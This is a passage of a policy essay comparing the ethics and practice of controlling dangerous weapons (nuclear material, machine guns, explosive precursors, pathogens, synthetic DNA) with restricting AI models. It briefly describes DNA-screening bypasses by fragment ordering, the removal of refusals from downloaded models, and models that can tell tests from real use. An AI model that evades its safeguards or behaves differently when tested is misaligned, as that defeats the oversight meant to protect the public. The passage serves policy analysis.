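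LaFollette's test compares expected harm with expected benefit. Expected harm depends on how likely the harm is, how serious it would be and how many people it would affect. As the possible harm grows, the state may act on weaker evidence. He applies the test to the policy of allowing an object, not to one owner's decision to have it. One drunk driver may get home without hurting anyone, but a law that let everyone drive drunk would certainly cause deaths. Bostrom's argument about the apocalyptic residual relies on the same effect of large numbers.

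Pistols are the hardest case for this test because people disagree about the benefits as well as the harms. Survey estimates that Straight cites range from about 65,000 to 3.6 million defensive gun uses a year in the United States. By 2019, Huemer himself considered the evidence inconclusive on most of the questions researchers had studied. A machine gun is little better than a pistol for defending a home but much better for attacking a crowd, so it probably fails. A grenade is even less useful indoors, and a nuclear bomb clearly fails.

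LaFollette proposes strict liability for handguns, which already applies to dynamite. Owners would have to pay for any harm done with their guns, even if they had not been careless or a thief had fired the shot, and they could buy insurance. This works only if somebody can pay. At $10 million a death, a bomb that killed 100,000 people would leave its owner owing $1 trillion.

The US Supreme Court's test depends on how common a weapon is. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the court struck down Washington's ban on keeping handguns at home. It held that the Constitution protects weapons "in common use at the time", and found support for this limit in a tradition of banning people from carrying "dangerous and unusual weapons". Handguns pass the test because so many Americans keep them for self-defence. The court treated M-16 rifles, which can fire automatically, as weapons that governments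 may ban. Grenades and nuclear bombs are both dangerous and unusual. New inventions can also be protected, as an article from the Independent Institute points out, because the court later held that the right covers arms that did not exist when the country was founded.

This test is partly circular. Machine guns are unusual in American homes partly because Congress has restricted them since 1934 and has barred civilians from buying new ones since 1986. Justice Stephen Breyer made a similar objection in his *Heller* dissent, arguing that if someone invented a very dangerous but useful weapon for self-defence, legislators would have to ban it before it became popular. A manufacturer could therefore win legal protection for a weapon by selling it quickly. *Heller* settles what American law protects, but a weapon's popularity is a poor moral reason to allow it.

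The table applies the three tests to the four weapons. The entries for grenades are the least certain.

| Weapon | Could an owner use it purely defensively? (Block) | Does expected harm exceed expected benefit? (LaFollette) | Is it in common use? (*Heller*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pistol | Yes, so allowed | Disputed | Yes, so protected |
| Machine gun | Yes, so allowed | Probably, so banned | No, so the state may ban it |
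| Grenade | Depends on the surroundings | Yes, so banned | No, so the state may ban it |
| Nuclear bomb | Not on Earth, so banned | Yes, so banned | No, so the state may ban it |

People can therefore agree to ban private nuclear bombs without agreeing on a reason. For anything less extreme, it matters which reason they had.

### Dangerous weapons and dangerous owners

All three tests concern the weapon, but the state can also restrict who may own one. An encyclopedia entry also titled *Gun Control* (2013) calls this "dangerous possessor gun control", which denies guns to people the state considers untrustworthy, perhaps because of their age, mental health or criminal record. People disagree about whom to exclude, but according to the entry nobody seems to think everyone should be allowed a gun. *Heller* did not cast doubt on long-standing bans on gun possession by felons and the mentally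 ill.

LaFollette thinks gun-rights advocates concede a lot by agreeing to this. Most American jurisdictions never let a felon own a gun again, even if the crime did not involve one. LaFollette's explanation is that felons as a group are more likely to commit crimes with guns, though probably most of them would not. Punishment doesn't explain the rule well, because felons who have served their sentences regain other rights, such as protection from unlawful searches, and drunk drivers eventually get their licences back. By accepting the rule, the NRA accepts that the state may restrict a harmless person because of what similar people do. A gun-rights advocate could answer that felons at least chose to commit a crime, but children and the mentally ill made no such choice, and hardly anyone wants to give all of them guns.

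Rules about who may own a pistol work tolerably well in principle, because murderers often have criminal records. Huemer cites figures from the 75 largest American counties in 1988, where more than 89 per cent of adult murderers already had an adult criminal record. Even a perfectly enforced ban on everyone with a record would have missed up to about one murderer in nine. Many people would accept that error rate for pistols, but it would be intolerable for a weapon that could destroy a city.

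A calculation shows why. Suppose a million people apply for each weapon, ten of them would use it to kill within a year, and screening stops nine of those ten. In each case, one would-be killer still gets the weapon. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Weapon | Deaths from one misuse | Deaths a year if screening misses 1 killer in 10 | Miss rate needed to keep deaths at 2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
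| Pistol | 2 | 2 | 1 in 10 |
| Grenade | 5 | 5 | 1 in 25 |
| Machine gun | 20 | 20 | 1 in 100 |
| Nuclear bomb | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

No background check or psychological test could come close to missing only one killer in 500,000 unless it rejected almost everyone. The other way to keep the average at two deaths a year is to consider fewer applicants. If screening still missed one killer in ten, the state could consider only 20 people for nuclear bombs, which would not be private ownership in any ordinary sense. Licensing therefore comes close to prohibition as the harm from one mistake grows, even though the applicants are no more likely to be killers.

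Screening also doesn't prevent theft. LaFollette cites an estimate of at least half a million stolen guns a year in the United States, which is about one for every 150 owners, using Huemer's figure of 77 million. An honest owner can also have an accident or a mental breakdown years after passing the test. Police and doctors can usually limit the damage from a pistol, but not from a nuclear bomb.

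### What the principle implies for other objects

The strongest reason for banning private nuclear bombs does not depend on their being weapons. It is that the state may keep an object from everyone, including people who would never misuse it, when four things are true:

- A single misuse could kill a very large number of people.
- Nobody can identify in advance nearly all the people who would misuse the object or lose control of it.
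- Neither defences nor the threat of punishment would prevent most of the harm.
- The benefits of private possession are too small to make up for the remaining risk.

These conditions would cover a jar of smallpox as well as a bomb. Huemer's theory also allows such a ban, because he does not think rights are absolute. He says the sheriff should frame the innocent person if that would prevent World War III. Even if a ban had to prevent a hundred deaths for every death it caused, a ban on private nuclear bombs would easily qualify, since hardly anyone could save a life with one.

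Someone who wants private access to a dangerous object must deny at least one of the four conditions or reject the principle. Rejecting it because most owners are innocent would also protect a peaceful owner of a nuclear bomb. The Blocks avoid that result, but their exemption for things that are not weapons is too generous. States allow nuclear power stations only under heavy regulation, and few people would let a neighbour run one without it. Common use doesn't justify an exemption either, since a product can have a billion users and still be dangerous.

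The condition about benefits is the most promising one to deny. Honest people lose almost nothing when nuclear bombs are banned, because they don't need one to work, learn or defend themselves. Their agreement about bombs therefore doesn't show whether they would accept a ban on something equally dangerous but very useful. A defender of access could go further and argue that the object serves a fundamental interest in LaFollette's sense. If using it were part of free inquiry or free speech, rather than just a convenient means to them, the state would need much stronger reasons to take it away.

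Dynamite is a closer comparison for a useful object. LaFollette notes that people may have it for purposes such as building a road, but not for recreation, hunting or protection, and that the law also restricts how they buy, store and use it. But even a terrible misuse of dynamite would destroy a building rather than a city, so some mistakes about who gets it are tolerable. An object as useful as dynamite and as destructive as a nuclear bomb would be much harder to license, and people would lose far more from a ban on it than from a ban on the bomb.

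## What makes controls on physical weapons work?

The fourth premise of the argument for restriction is that restriction would keep the capability from most would-be attackers. A ban can be well justified and still fail to do this. Governments have tried for decades to keep physical weapons from would-be attackers, and they have succeeded much more with some weapons than with others, mostly for practical reasons.

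### Nuclear material

Nuclear controls have the best record. Bostrom counted nine states with nuclear weapons in 2019, and as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one. The controls work mainly because governments guard plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which only an industrial plant can produce. During the Second World War, the United States put up one of the largest buildings in the world at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to enrich uranium. Modern centrifuges take up far less space, but they need special materials and precisely made parts, and many governments restrict exports of both. Secrecy matters less, since the basic principles of a bomb have been in textbooks for decades.

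The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. In 2024 it applied these checks, called safeguards, in 190 states, and its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. They compare a plant's records with the material they measure there, and they leave seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. If a state diverts roughly enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, the agency aims to detect this within a month, according to its report on Iran (IAEA, 2025).

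Inspectors fell behind that schedule in Iran in 2025. In July, the month after military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites, the agency reminded Iran that a check of its enriched uranium was overdue. That November, the head of the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to most of the undamaged sites, but that Iran had still not accounted for the damaged ones or the material in them. The IAEA has also concluded, about two decades late, that Iran ran an undeclared nuclear programme at three locations, and possibly more, until the early 2000s. The agency could not tell whether the material from that programme was still outside its control.

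Inspection also can't stop a government that is willing to be caught. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Individuals, unlike North Korea, can't build an enrichment plant, so they would have to steal the material for a bomb or get it from a state.

### Machine guns

American law has treated machine guns differently from other guns since the National Firearms Act of 1934. The act kept them legal but created a federal register and taxed each sale $200, roughly the price of a Thompson submachine gun at the time. A buyer today sends fingerprints and a photograph to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), passes a background check and waits for approval before collecting the gun. In 1986 Congress froze the supply, so civilians can buy only machine guns that were already lawfully owned that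 May. There are about 176,000 of these, and many sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

Owners of registered machine guns hardly ever use them in crimes. Accounts of the law usually cite just two murders with lawfully registered machine guns since 1934, one of them by a police officer in Ohio in 1988. The register is confidential, so outsiders can't check this figure, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds to matter in a country with more than 10,000 gun murders a year. Registration seems to explain more of this record than the freeze on new registrations does, because the head of the ATF was already telling Congress in the 1980s that registered machine guns were not a significant crime problem. Part of the explanation may be that people willing to send their fingerprints to the government are unusually law-abiding, and that a pistol is enough for most murderers.

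The law works less well for guns that never enter the register. A coin-sized part called a switch can make an ordinary pistol fire automatically. The law counts the switch itself as a machine gun, but people smuggle switches in or make them on 3D printers. The ATF recovered 5,454 such conversion devices between 2017 and 2021, more than six times as many as in the previous five years.

The legal definition of a machine gun has caused trouble too. In 2017 a gunman in Las Vegas killed 60 people with the help of bump stocks, attachments that let a rifle fire almost as fast as a machine gun. The government then reclassified bump stocks as machine guns, but in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that they do not meet the definition in the 1934 act.

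### Explosives and their ingredients

Explosives are harder to control because mines, quarries and demolition companies use large amounts of them. In Britain, the police decide who may acquire most explosives, and the places that store them need a licence. The European Union (EU) introduced rules, which Britain adopted, that require manufacturers to mark commercial explosives with a unique code and each company that handles them to keep records. Police can then trace stolen explosives to their last lawful owner.

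These rules don't stop people from making explosives at home from ordinary products, so governments also restrict some of the ingredients, known as precursors. Since 2021, an EU regulation has barred the public from buying certain chemicals above set strengths, though member states may license individuals to buy stronger versions of some of them. Shops and online marketplaces must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. In Britain, a member of the public can apply to the Home Office for a licence, and the seller must check it along with photo identification. Businesses and farmers are exempt from the ban because they need the chemicals for their work.

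Anders Breivik exploited farmers' access to these materials before the current rules existed. He registered a farming company, ordered several tonnes of fertiliser and used some of it in a bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in July 2011. Norway's security service had received his name on a customs list months earlier, because of a small order from a chemical supplier in Poland, but it did not act in time. The brothers who planned the Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people in 2017, got relatives and acquaintances to order chemicals for them. In both cases the buyers looked to the sellers like ordinary customers.

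It is hard to say how many bombings the rules have prevented, because nobody counts the people who gave up on building a bomb. When the EU replaced its first regulation on explosives precursors, it judged that the old rules had helped, but not enough.

### How a licence works

The United States licenses work with dangerous pathogens and toxins through the Federal Select Agent Program, which began in 2003, after the anthrax letters. Its list includes the organisms that cause anthrax, smallpox and plague, as well as toxins such as ricin. At the end of 2024, 230 institutions were registered with the program and 8,902 people had permission to handle something on the list.

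A university that wants to study plague must submit an application naming the organism, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who would have access. The FBI then checks those people against official records for anything that legally disqualifies them, which it rarely finds. In 2024 the programme granted 4,210 approvals and barred 18 people, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. For plague and other agents in the most dangerous category, the university must also judge for itself whether each person is suitable, both before and after they start work.

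A registration covers only the work described in the application, and scientists need permission to change their aims. The programme approved 551 changes to existing work plans in 2024. It also has rules on laboratory design, locks and stock records, and inspectors visit to check compliance before the university may acquire any plague bacteria.

Even then, nobody may send the bacteria without prior authorisation. The programme approved 231 transfers in 2024. A national database records which institutions have which agents and who has access to them, and laboratories must report any theft, loss or release immediately. In 2024 they reported no thefts, nine losses and 273 releases. Releases include accidents that expose a worker, and none of them made anyone ill. Inspectors visit repeatedly, and carried out 196 inspections that year. Registration and personal approvals must normally be renewed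 every three years.

If the university breaks the rules, the programme can suspend or revoke its registration, though it suspended or revoked no one's registration in 2024. A university that leaves voluntarily must prove that it has destroyed its plague bacteria or passed them to another registered laboratory, because otherwise it could still have them after losing permission.

According to the programme, work in registered laboratories has caused no deaths among their staff since 2003, and no reported illness among the public. That is a good safety record, but it is little evidence about people who never apply, and many of the listed organisms occur in nature. Laboratories notified the programme 1,484 times in 2024 that they had identified a listed agent or toxin, often in samples from patients or animals. A records check also can't reveal what someone intends to do, so it offers little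 protection against an insider like Bruce Ivins.

Licensing also delays honest researchers. Two of the 15 new applications that the programme considered in 2024 dated from 2019. The checks depend on steady funding, too. The Federal Select Agent Program (2026) had to limit its work for 43 days in autumn 2025, when its funding lapsed, and some inspection reports came out late.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

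Licensing who can hold a virus works less well if people can buy the genetic material to make one. Companies have sold DNA to order for decades, and until recently American companies checked those orders mostly voluntarily. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the problem back to at least 2006, when a *Guardian* reporter invented a company and had a short piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. Some suppliers responded by forming groups that agreed to screen orders and customers. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010. A stricter rule for federally funded researchers was due to take effect in April 2025, but President Trump rescinded it in May.

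In *Assembling unregulated DNA segments bypasses synthesis screening*, Edison, Toner and Esvelt (2026) tested how well the voluntary system worked. With law enforcement's knowledge, they ordered pieces of DNA from the 1918 influenza virus, and in some cases from the gene for ricin, from 38 suppliers. They used a pseudonym and the office address of a nonprofit that had no laboratory. Each piece was legal to sell, because American rules covered the complete dangerous sequences but not parts of them. Thirty-six suppliers sent the DNA, and only one of those asked for evidence of authorisation, for the ricin but not the influenza.

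The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, the main industry group, called the study misleading. It argued that the suppliers knew the orders were connected to well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that its members had screened them correctly. This is hard to reconcile with the pseudonym and the office address. But several members told Edison and colleagues that they had recognised the sequences and shipped them anyway, because each piece was legal and harmless on its own. Their screening software had worked, but the rules gave them no reason to act on the results. A company that held up legal orders would lose customers to less careful competitors, and no company could see what a customer had bought from the others.

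The study showed that a voluntary check at the right place stopped almost nobody. Edison and colleagues report that when France publicised binding rules in 2024, suppliers with French customers began to adopt screening tools they had previously turned down, including free ones. The study did not show that an amateur could start a pandemic. Turning DNA into an infectious virus is a further and harder step, and Edison and colleagues think the 1918 virus is unlikely to cause a pandemic today because people have some immunity from related strains.

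The United States has now adopted a partial screening requirement. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026 and that takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers, who must screen orders with approved software, verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Buyers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy also requires new benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory, to block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised.

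The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, so it is unlikely to cover a lone attacker, who probably wouldn't have a federal grant. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) quotes Kevin Esvelt, one of the three researchers behind the test orders, who thinks the policy will still make misuse harder. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the benchtop machines that laboratories already own, because manufacturers don't have to buy them back or replace them. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American screening standards to keep their American customers. But Edison and colleagues did not test any Chinese suppliers, which have an estimated 40 per cent of the world market.

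### Five conditions for control

The successes and failures of these regimes suggest five conditions that make a weapon easier to control:

1. Inspectors, sellers or police can recognise the item.
2. The item depends on a control point, meaning a scarce material, machine or supplier through which it must pass.
3. The authorities can detect possession by someone without permission.
4. Legitimate users are few, or can use something else instead.
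5. The authorities can reverse a mistake, for example by taking the item back before it does harm.

None of the regimes fully meets all five. The ratings in the table are rough judgements.

| Regime | Recognisable | Control point | Detectable possession | Few users, or substitutes | Reversible mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Yes | Strong | Good at declared sites | Yes | Mostly, if found before use |
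| Machine guns | Mostly | Strong for factory-made guns, weak for switches | Good for registered guns only | Yes | Yes, by seizure |
| Explosives and precursors | Explosives yes, precursors less so | Weak for precursors | Poor | No | Only before use |
| Pathogens | Yes, with a laboratory test | Partial, since many occur in nature | Poor outside registered laboratories | Yes | Not after release |
| Synthetic DNA | Mostly | Suppliers, but benchtop machines weaken it | Poor after delivery | No | Rarely |

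The control point probably matters most, because it can make up for poor detection. Police don't need to search houses for plutonium as long as nobody can get any without running a large plant or stealing from one. Machine guns were also easier to control while they came from factories, but this began to change once people could print the necessary part at home. A control point also doesn't help if nobody is required to use it. Nearly every order of synthetic DNA passed through a supplier who could have checked it, but 36 of 38 suppliers filled the test orders.

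Recognition can fail because of a legal definition, as with bump stocks, or because someone redesigns the item. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which researchers from Microsoft and several other organisations used AI to redesign dangerous proteins, and some screening tools missed the resulting DNA orders. After the team updated the software, it caught all but 3 per cent. Developers can therefore fix screening tools, but somebody has to find the weakness before an attacker does.

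The more legitimate users there are, the less closely anyone can watch them. In 2024, the pathogen programme carried out about one inspection for every 45 people with access. At that ratio, the EU's roughly 9 million farms would require 200,000 inspections a year for fertiliser alone, even counting only one person per farm. Governments instead rely on shopkeepers to notice suspicious customers, which failed with Breivik because he didn't seem suspicious enough.

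Mistakes are easiest to reverse when the item is a single object that stays in one place. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, and inspectors later checked that the material was accounted for. But a thief who steals a vial of bacteria can grow more before the police recover it. Knowledge is even harder to take back. Epstein and colleagues recall that in 2018 scientists published a method for building horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. A government could have asked the journal to remove the article, but the journal couldn't have removed the copies that readers had already saved.

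### Controls that only slow people down

A control can be worthwhile even if determined people get around it. The 1986 freeze on machine guns raised the price of a lawful one far beyond what most people would pay. Limits on explosive precursors force a bomb-maker to use weaker ingredients, get a false identity or involve other people, and each of these takes time and creates another chance for someone to call the police. Many would-be attackers are impulsive or incompetent, so even small obstacles may stop a good share of them.

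Some attackers who can't get one weapon will switch to another. In Nice in 2016, a man killed 86 people with a truck, more than most terrorist bombs have killed, and limits on bomb-making chemicals would not have prevented it. Substitution is less of a problem for nuclear weapons, because nothing else an individual could easily get comes close to destroying a city.

The tolerable amount of leakage depends on how much harm each successful attack would do, as it does for defences. If a control reduced successful attacks from an average of one a year to one every ten years, there would still be a 63 per cent chance of at least one within a decade. For attacks that could kill millions, such a control would mainly give people time to build defences.

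## Where does the comparison with weapons fail for software?

Governments control plutonium and machine guns by controlling where physical objects go. An AI model is a file, and how hard it is to control depends on who holds it. A closed model that people can reach only through its developer's service can be easier to control than a rifle, but once people have downloaded a model, it is harder to control than almost any weapon.

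### The five conditions applied to AI

The first condition is that inspectors can recognise the item. A computer can recognise a known model file by calculating a short fingerprint of it and checking that against a list. But changing one of the model's billions of numbers gives the file a new fingerprint and leaves the model working as before. Inspectors also can't tell what a model can do from the file alone. Someone has to run and test it, and testers may miss abilities that users later find. A company that hosts a model knows which one it is running, but has difficulty recognising dangerous requests because attackers and defenders often ask the same questions.

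Training is a strong control point for AI, because the most capable models need a data centre full of specialised chips that few companies can make. This limits who can build a model but not who can copy one. The developer of a closed model can also control its use, because every request must pass through the developer's own service. For a downloaded model, the main remaining obstacle is hardware. A model with a trillion weights takes up 500 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, far more than an ordinary laptop's memory, so most people would have to rent machines to run it. Smaller models run on a gaming computer.

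A downloaded model is very hard to detect. The file can sit encrypted on a memory card and, unlike nuclear material, gives off no radiation. Users of a hosted model never possess it, so the police have no copy to look for in their homes. The provider has a record of accounts and requests, but users can hide their identity with a false name or a stolen account.

Neither kind of model meets the fourth condition, that legitimate users are few or can use something else. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had permission to handle the most dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States, while ChatGPT has about 135,000 times as many weekly users.

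The last condition is that the authorities can reverse a mistake. A provider can ban a user in minutes or withdraw a model from everyone, as Anthropic did when it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But it can't take back the answers people already have, and if a thief copies the weights, the developer loses control of them for good. The theft may also go unnoticed, because a stolen rifle is missing from its owner's cabinet while a copied file is still where it was.

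### One tool with many uses

AI has so many legitimate users because it is general-purpose. A grenade has one main use, so a legislator considering a ban only has to decide what that use is worth. The same AI model can explain a diagnosis to a patient, find the error in a program, draft a letter to a landlord and help someone plan an attack, and a ban would remove all of these uses.

By LaFollette's standard, a general AI model is not inherently dangerous, because its developers did not design it to hurt people and they try to make it safer. But nobody designed smallpox to hurt people either, so "AI isn't a weapon" is a weak reason for letting everyone have it. The better reason is that honest people would lose so much under a ban. In the earlier illustration, one user in 10 million attempts an attack each year, so a ban would take the model away from 9,999,999 harmless people for each attacker.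 A ban on all capable AI would resemble the ban on glass in Bostrom's imaginary history more than any real weapons ban.

How much people would lose from a restriction depends on what they could use instead. Someone who wants help with a letter would hardly notice having to use last year's model, but a biologist working on a new drug might lose a great deal. Under a ban on models above a certain level of ability, people would lose the difference in value between the best model and the best permitted one, which is much less than the whole value of AI. This is a fair reply to people who compare restriction to banning electricity. The reply gets weaker over time if the limit stays fixed while the best models improve, because people then give up more every year.

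The comparison with weapons also exaggerates what a model can do by itself. A nuclear bomb can destroy a city on its own, but someone with a model's advice about a biological virus still needs materials and equipment, which governments can restrict instead of the model. With hacking, governments have much less to restrict apart from the model.

One compromise is to restrict the dangerous capability and leave the rest of the model alone. Developers can keep certain material out of the training data, train the model to refuse, or use classifiers to block requests. These methods work best for narrow knowledge that few honest people need, such as the production steps for a nerve agent, and work badly when the danger comes from a general skill. A security flaw is a kind of programming mistake, so a model that is good at finding mistakes will also be good at finding security flaws, and it is hard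 to see how a developer could remove one ability and keep the other. A provider can still block some requests about security flaws, but people who download a model can train its refusals away and don't have to run a classifier.

### Where would a law draw the line?

A legal restriction on the most capable models has to define them. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same figure.

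For a standard language model, a simple formula gives the approximate training compute:

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 500 billion weights therefore reaches 10^26 operations after training on about 33 trillion tokens. Developers know both numbers before they start, and an inspector can check the total against the number of chips and how long they ran.

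Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, object that compute is a poor guide to danger, because a limit based on it misses harmful systems that need little compute and catches harmless ones that need a lot. They note that Chinese companies trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with American export controls. They also cite the Ukrainian military's use of models with only millions of weights, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. The Ukrainian example matters less for private access, because a small targeting model for an army's drones doesn't let one person kill thousands.

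Improving efficiency is a more serious problem. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take an eighth of that in 2026, which is below the threshold. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to regulate more and more developers. They can also set different thresholds for different kinds of model, as the 2023 order did when it set one a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

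Gupta and Reddie also argue that compute limits are easy to bargain away when nobody has defined the harm they are supposed to prevent. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued rules on exports of advanced chips and model weights that relied heavily on compute. Within four months, under a new president, the department announced it would rescind the rules because they burdened industry and damaged diplomatic relations. According to Gupta and Reddie, the department did not address the specific misuse the rules were supposed to prevent.

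Model size is even easier to check than compute, because anyone with the file can count the weights, but it is a worse guide to ability. Developers can train a small model for longer, or train it on a larger model's answers, and a good small model in 2026 can outperform a much larger one from 2023. A size limit would also encourage developers to make small models as capable as possible, and those are the easiest to run at home.

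Regulators could instead test what a model can do. Gupta and Reddie prefer this approach and propose regularly updated tests. They would treat an AI system as weaponized if someone deliberately uses it to cause harm, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so. Their definition is much closer to what people fear, but it is broad enough to include any system that can produce attacks on previously unknown software flaws, whatever its developer intended. OpenAI's "Critical" rating means that the GPT-6.2 models can do this with the right tools, so the definition might count a model that ordinary subscribers use for spreadsheets as weaponized. The result would depend on whether regulators tested the model with its safeguards on. Testing it that way would be reasonable for a hosted model, but for a downloadable one they would have to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards.

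Test results also depend on how hard the testers try and which tools they give the model. A model that passes in March could fail in June because someone has written better software to go with it. Some models can tell a test from real use. Testers can also measure a model's full ability only once it exists, and by then a thief could steal it. Compute and tests work better together, with compute used to decide which developers have to test their models and the test results used to decide what restrictions follow. A small, dangerous model could still escape notice, but most developers would avoid an expensive test they don't need.

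### What happened when governments tried to control information

A model file is easy to copy, so attempts to control information may be a better guide to restricting AI than attempts to control plutonium. American courts have dealt with three well-known examples.

In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from unclassified sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which can make information about nuclear weapons secret even when a private person works it out alone. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publication. He accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. That September, before an appeals court had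 ruled, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* ran the article in its November issue.

The information in Morland's article got out, but no private group has built a hydrogen bomb with it, because that still takes a national weapons programme and material that is very hard to get. Someone who downloads a published model, by contrast, needs only a computer to run it.

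Encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, had no such control point. Until 1996, American export law treated most strong encryption software as a munition, on the same list as tanks and missiles. Posting a program on the internet could count as exporting it. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread abroad after its release in 1991, and prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters printed the code, took the books abroad and scanned the pages into a computer.

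Two lawsuits challenged the rules as violations of free speech. In one, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. A district court ruled that source code, the form in which programmers write and read a program, is speech, and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, an unlawful requirement to get permission before publishing. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one, but stressed that it was not calling all software expressive. The court then withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because the government relaxed its rules in January 2000. The panel's opinion is therefore not a binding precedent, though people often cite it as if it settled that code is speech.

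The other case did produce a binding ruling, though a narrow one. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. He lost in the district court, which considered the programs functional rather than expressive. The Sixth Circuit reversed in 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court added that what the code does also matters, and that national security might justify some restrictions. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

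The controls did not keep strong encryption from spreading, but they weakened ordinary products. American companies sold foreign customers web browsers with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, while Americans could use 128-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of the weaker keys in eight days. Twenty years later, security researchers found that attackers could still force many websites to fall back on the old export-grade encryption. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, a device that would allow strong encryption but let government agencies hold the keys. Castro (2026) recalls in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw in the chip, and that the administration eventually gave up on it.

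The dispute over 3D-printed guns began in 2013, when Cody Wilson's company, Defense Distributed, posted files for a plastic pistol called the Liberator. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days, before the State Department told the company to take them down. The company sued in 2015. The next year the Fifth Circuit refused to let it repost the files while the case continued, partly because the files would stay online permanently even if the government eventually won. The court did not decide whether the files were speech. The Trump administration settled the case in 2018 and agreed to let the company publish. A federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement at the request of several states and later ruled that the government had not followed the proper procedure. New rules moved control of the files to the Commerce Department, which requires a licence to post some ready-to-print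 gun files online. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit lifted an injunction against part of this change because Congress had barred courts from reviewing it.

Gun files stayed easy to find for these eight years. They have made untraceable guns easier to get, but the first Liberator was a poor single-shot weapon, and better designs usually take some metal parts and patience to build.

### Would model weights count as speech?

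Junger's case is the best argument that model weights would count as speech. Researchers publish weights partly to share their ideas, and others study them to learn how the model works. But nobody can read a trillion numbers the way a programmer reads source code, and the file means almost nothing to a person until a computer runs it. A judge could reasonably conclude that weights are more like a machine than a text.

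Even if courts ruled that model weights are speech, the government might still be able to restrict their publication. In 2001 the Second Circuit held that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech, but it still upheld an order that stopped a hacker magazine from posting it, because the law concerned what the program did and not the ideas in it. A law against publishing models that have shown they can help design a pandemic virus could be defended on the same grounds. A law that required a licence to publish any AI research would be much harder to defend.

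If a restriction applied to a hosted model, whose developer doesn't publish the weights, the dispute would be about the model's answers or users' right to receive them, rather than the weights. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech. All of these rulings concern the American Constitution, and other countries may protect speech less.

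### The dispute over cryptography in December 2026

In the second half of 2026, the potential for AI models to make mathematical discoveries again made cryptography a test of whether governments can restrict mathematical knowledge. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects American ones. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

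On 2 December the NSA publicly urged operators of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the official post-quantum standards. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

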